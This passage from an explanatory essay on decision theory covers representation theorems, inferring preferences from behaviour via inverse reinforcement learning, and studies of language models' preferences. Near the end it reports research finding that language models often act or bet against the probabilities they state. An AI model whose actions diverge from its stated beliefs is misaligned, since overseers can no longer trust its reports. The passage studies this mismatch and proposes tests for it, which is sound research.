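So far the rule has stayed fixed. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we change the rule as well. We can give the farmer a belief function that runs from 1 to 10:

b(s) = 9 × P(s) + 1.

Her degrees of belief in dry, normal and wet weather are now 3.7, 4.6 and 3.7. These are not probabilities even on a different scale, because her degree of belief in "dry or normal" is 7.3, while the separate figures for dry and normal add up to 8.3. She now multiplies each utility by her degree of belief in the state, adds up the results, and subtracts the plain sum of the utilities. Rice scores 623 − 155 = 468, the mixture 609 − 150 = 459 and barley 480 − 120 = 360. Each score is exactly nine times the expected utility, so she makes the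 same choices as before.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* uses this example to examine when two such descriptions are equivalent. Zynda's function looks like a change of notation, because we can convert b into P and back without losing information, and both rank the three kinds of weather in the same order. The rescaled crop table is a more serious rival, because it implies that the farmer thinks a different kind of weather is most likely.

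### Whether utilities are real

How much this matters depends on what credences and utilities are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists regard a utility function as only a convenient summary of preferences. For them, the two crop tables summarise the same preferences, and it makes no sense to ask which is true. Others think utilities measure something in the mind, such as strength of desire. These theorists disagree among themselves about whether preferences define that quantity or are only one source of evidence about it, alongside others such as introspection.

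Meacham and Weisberg reject the idea that a representation theorem can define credence and utility. A theorem shows only that we can describe a person as having certain credences and utilities, and such a description may be false, just as it would be false to describe a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head and acquires all of Moriarty's credences and utilities, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the acts that keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem would still assign him his old credences and utilities.

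Somebody who accepts the definition will say that this is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg then ask whether the definition is supposed to fit real people. If it is, the evidence counts against it. Some people drive three miles to save ten cents a gallon on petrol and spend more on the trip than they save. Many would cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. If the definition only introduces new technical terms, it applies to nobody who violates the axioms. It would also make the advice to maximise expected utility impossible to disobey, because anyone who had credences and utilities would, by definition, already be maximising expected utility.

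Lewis's view is less vulnerable to these objections because it requires only a rough fit and also uses other principles. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if a rough fit is enough, other theories of choice fit people better. They also point out that belief affects much more than choice. People who know that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid one. This makes it harder to infer beliefs from actions, but it also lets an interpreter use what people fear and remember, as well as what they choose, as evidence.

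### Learning the rule from data

If we don't know which rule people follow, we can try to learn it from their choices. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published what was then the largest experiment on risky choice. Across almost 10,000 different problems, online participants chose between gambles with money prizes and, in most cases, stated probabilities. The researchers then trained neural networks to predict the choices, varying the kinds of rule each could learn. One could learn any utility function but had to use the probabilities as given. Another could also learn weights for the probabilities. A third could value a gamble by any formula that didn't depend on the alternative, and a fourth didn't have that restriction.

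The networks learned utility functions and weights that resembled those psychologists had proposed. With enough data, however, the unrestricted network predicted best, which suggests that how people value a gamble depends on the other gambles on offer. Neither expected utility nor Quiggin's formula can represent this, because both score each option separately. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that mixes two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles. It predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network. But the networks were predicting the share of participants who would choose each gamble, so some of this apparent mixing may reflect differences between people.

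In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues found a bias in the online data. When one gamble stochastically dominated the other, online participants chose more randomly than people in laboratory studies did. Adding noise to a network trained on laboratory data improved its predictions of the online choices. In 2025 Ori Plonsky and colleagues predicted choices better than large neural networks did by building elements of a psychological theory into a learning program. According to that theory, people estimate the average payoff but also imagine possible results in biased ways, for example by treating all of them as equally likely.

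These studies have made choices easier to predict, but predicting people's choices doesn't reveal what they want. A model may show that the farmer gives too little weight to wet years, but not whether she endorses that caution or would want to correct it.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

The same problem arises when researchers try to build AI systems that learn people's goals from their behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every act optimal.

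Such programs often assume that people follow the softmax rule, in which case an observer can learn more from noisy choices than from consistent ones. If a farmer always sows rice, the observer learns only that she ranks rice first. But if she sows rice 45 per cent of the time, the mixture 41 per cent and barley 14 per cent, an observer who knows that β is 0.1 can calculate the gaps in expected utility. He takes the logarithms of the ratios between these frequencies and divides by β, which puts rice about 1 above the mixture and the mixture about 11 above barley. If he doesn't know β, he learns only the relative size of the two gaps.

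Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour by itself can't separate what a person wants from how she falls short of getting it. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so the farmer's choices are compatible with her wanting anything whatever. For example, all of these descriptions fit everything she does:

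- She is perfectly rational, and the only thing she values is doing exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational, always picks the worst act by her own standards, and values doing anything else.
- She values nothing, and her planner simply produces this behaviour.

The second part of the result is that we can't rule these out, however contrived they seem, by looking for the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. To show this, we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program.

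1. Any planner and reward function that explain her behaviour also give us a program for producing it, since we can run the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
2. Given that shortest program, we need only a few more lines to define a reward of 1 for doing what it prescribes and 0 for anything else, and to add a planner that always takes the highest reward.
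3. The first description on the list is therefore within a small fixed length of the simplest explanation possible. Similar arguments cover the other two.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the true account of a person is probably longer, because it also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. They conclude that a program needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation. Lewis's Principle of Charity is one such assumption. People constantly agree about one another's mistakes, for instance that somebody who loses at chess was usually trying to win. The theorem implies that this agreement depends on shared assumptions as well as behaviour.

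If the program assumes the wrong decision rule, it will record a person's errors as her values. Suppose the farmer squares her chances but regards this as a bad habit. Her utility for a normal year's mixed harvest is 60, and she is indifferent between that harvest and a 0.775 chance of the best one, since 0.775² is about 0.6. A program that assumes she maximises expected utility will set the mixed harvest's utility at 77.5. Measuring every harvest this way, it will score the mixture at 69.5, barley at 63.2 and rice at 59.7, and advise her to sow the mixture. By her own standards, she should sow rice. The program predicts her choices among the crops correctly, so watching her sow wouldn't reveal its error.

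In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman gave a similar example about temptation. Somebody sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. A program that assumes consistent planning infers that she likes doughnuts best. One that allows for temptation can infer that she wanted the vegetarian meal, because she could have reached the doughnuts by a shorter route.

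Later work has examined how accurate the assumed rule must be. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed in 2023 that a small error in the rule can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong if the error takes the worst possible form. Under further assumptions, which they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the rule. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, however, found in 2024 that even mild mistakes about how a person chooses, including how heavily she discounts the future, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

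Language models may infer preferences using a mistaken rule for how people choose. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict choices from Peterson's experiment. The predictions assumed that people come closer to maximising average winnings than they really did. People make much the same assumption when they interpret one another, and the models' inferences about what somebody wanted agreed closely with human ones.

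### What language models prefer

We can also treat a language model as the agent to interpret. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2025, asking models which of two described states of the world they would prefer, for a large number of pairs. They gave each option x an average utility μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers so that the probability of preferring x to y,

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

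fitted the answers as well as possible. Here Φ turns a gap in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. More capable models gave more decisive answers and fewer circular ones, and a single set of utilities fitted their answers better.

To test expected utility, the researchers also offered the models lotteries. They estimated each lottery's utility from the models' choices involving it and compared this with the expected utility calculated from its prizes. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, both for lotteries with stated probabilities and for uncertain situations in which the models had to judge the chances themselves.

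Mazeika and colleagues' most discussed finding was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than lives in others. They had made the model pick one of two options. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in 2025 that such results are very sensitive to how researchers ask the question. When they also let the model answer that it had no preference, much of the apparent ranking disappeared.

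A related difficulty is that a model sometimes picks whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues counted this as indifference, but it could also mean that the model has no settled preference, as with the farmer's rice and barley. The small-improvement test could distinguish the two. The difference matters for the expected utility test because a model that always chose the first option would be counted as indifferent between everything and would pass perfectly.

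### Whether language models act on the beliefs they state

An interpreter can ask a language model for a probability and then see what the model does. In 2025 Arka Pal and colleagues found that models often bet against the probabilities they had stated. In a simulated betting market, some didn't even bet on the side their estimates favoured. This happened with strong models too, including some whose stated probabilities were well calibrated.

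*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests how models' stated probabilities relate to their actions by telling the models how probable something must be before they act on it. If the instruction is to act only above 0.7, we can use many cases to estimate the stated probability at which a model starts to act, and compare it with 0.7. Capable models' stated probabilities contained a great deal of information about the facts, but the point at which a model started to act need not match its instructions. Even weaker models' actions still varied systematically, as if each model had an underlying degree of belief. The study concludes that such models can usefully be said to have degrees of belief, although they may not hold them as probabilities. A model asked to act doesn't necessarily work out the probability it would have stated and then apply the rule.

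This kind of mismatch doesn't show which part is at fault. If a model told to act above 0.7 acts only when its stated degree of belief is above 0.8, it may be applying the wrong threshold, or its actual degree of belief may be lower than it states. According to the study, different behaviour in betting tasks could also be due to risk aversion.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that avoids part of this problem by assuming nothing about the model's preferences. Suppose the farmer says every spring that the chance of a wet year is 0.3, but sows rice in some years and barley in others. If 60 per cent of her rice years turn out wet, her choices reflect information that her stated credence doesn't, perhaps because her joints ache before a wet year. She can't have been acting on a credence of 0.3 every year, whatever her utilities are.

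To test a language model, researchers record its stated probability, its action and the truth, which they keep from the model. They then train one program to predict the truth from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. The model fails if including the action improves the prediction, because no rational agent with that probability as its belief would have acted as the model did, even allowing for noisy choice. However, a model can pass without acting on its beliefs at all, for example by always taking the same action, which would carry no information about the truth.
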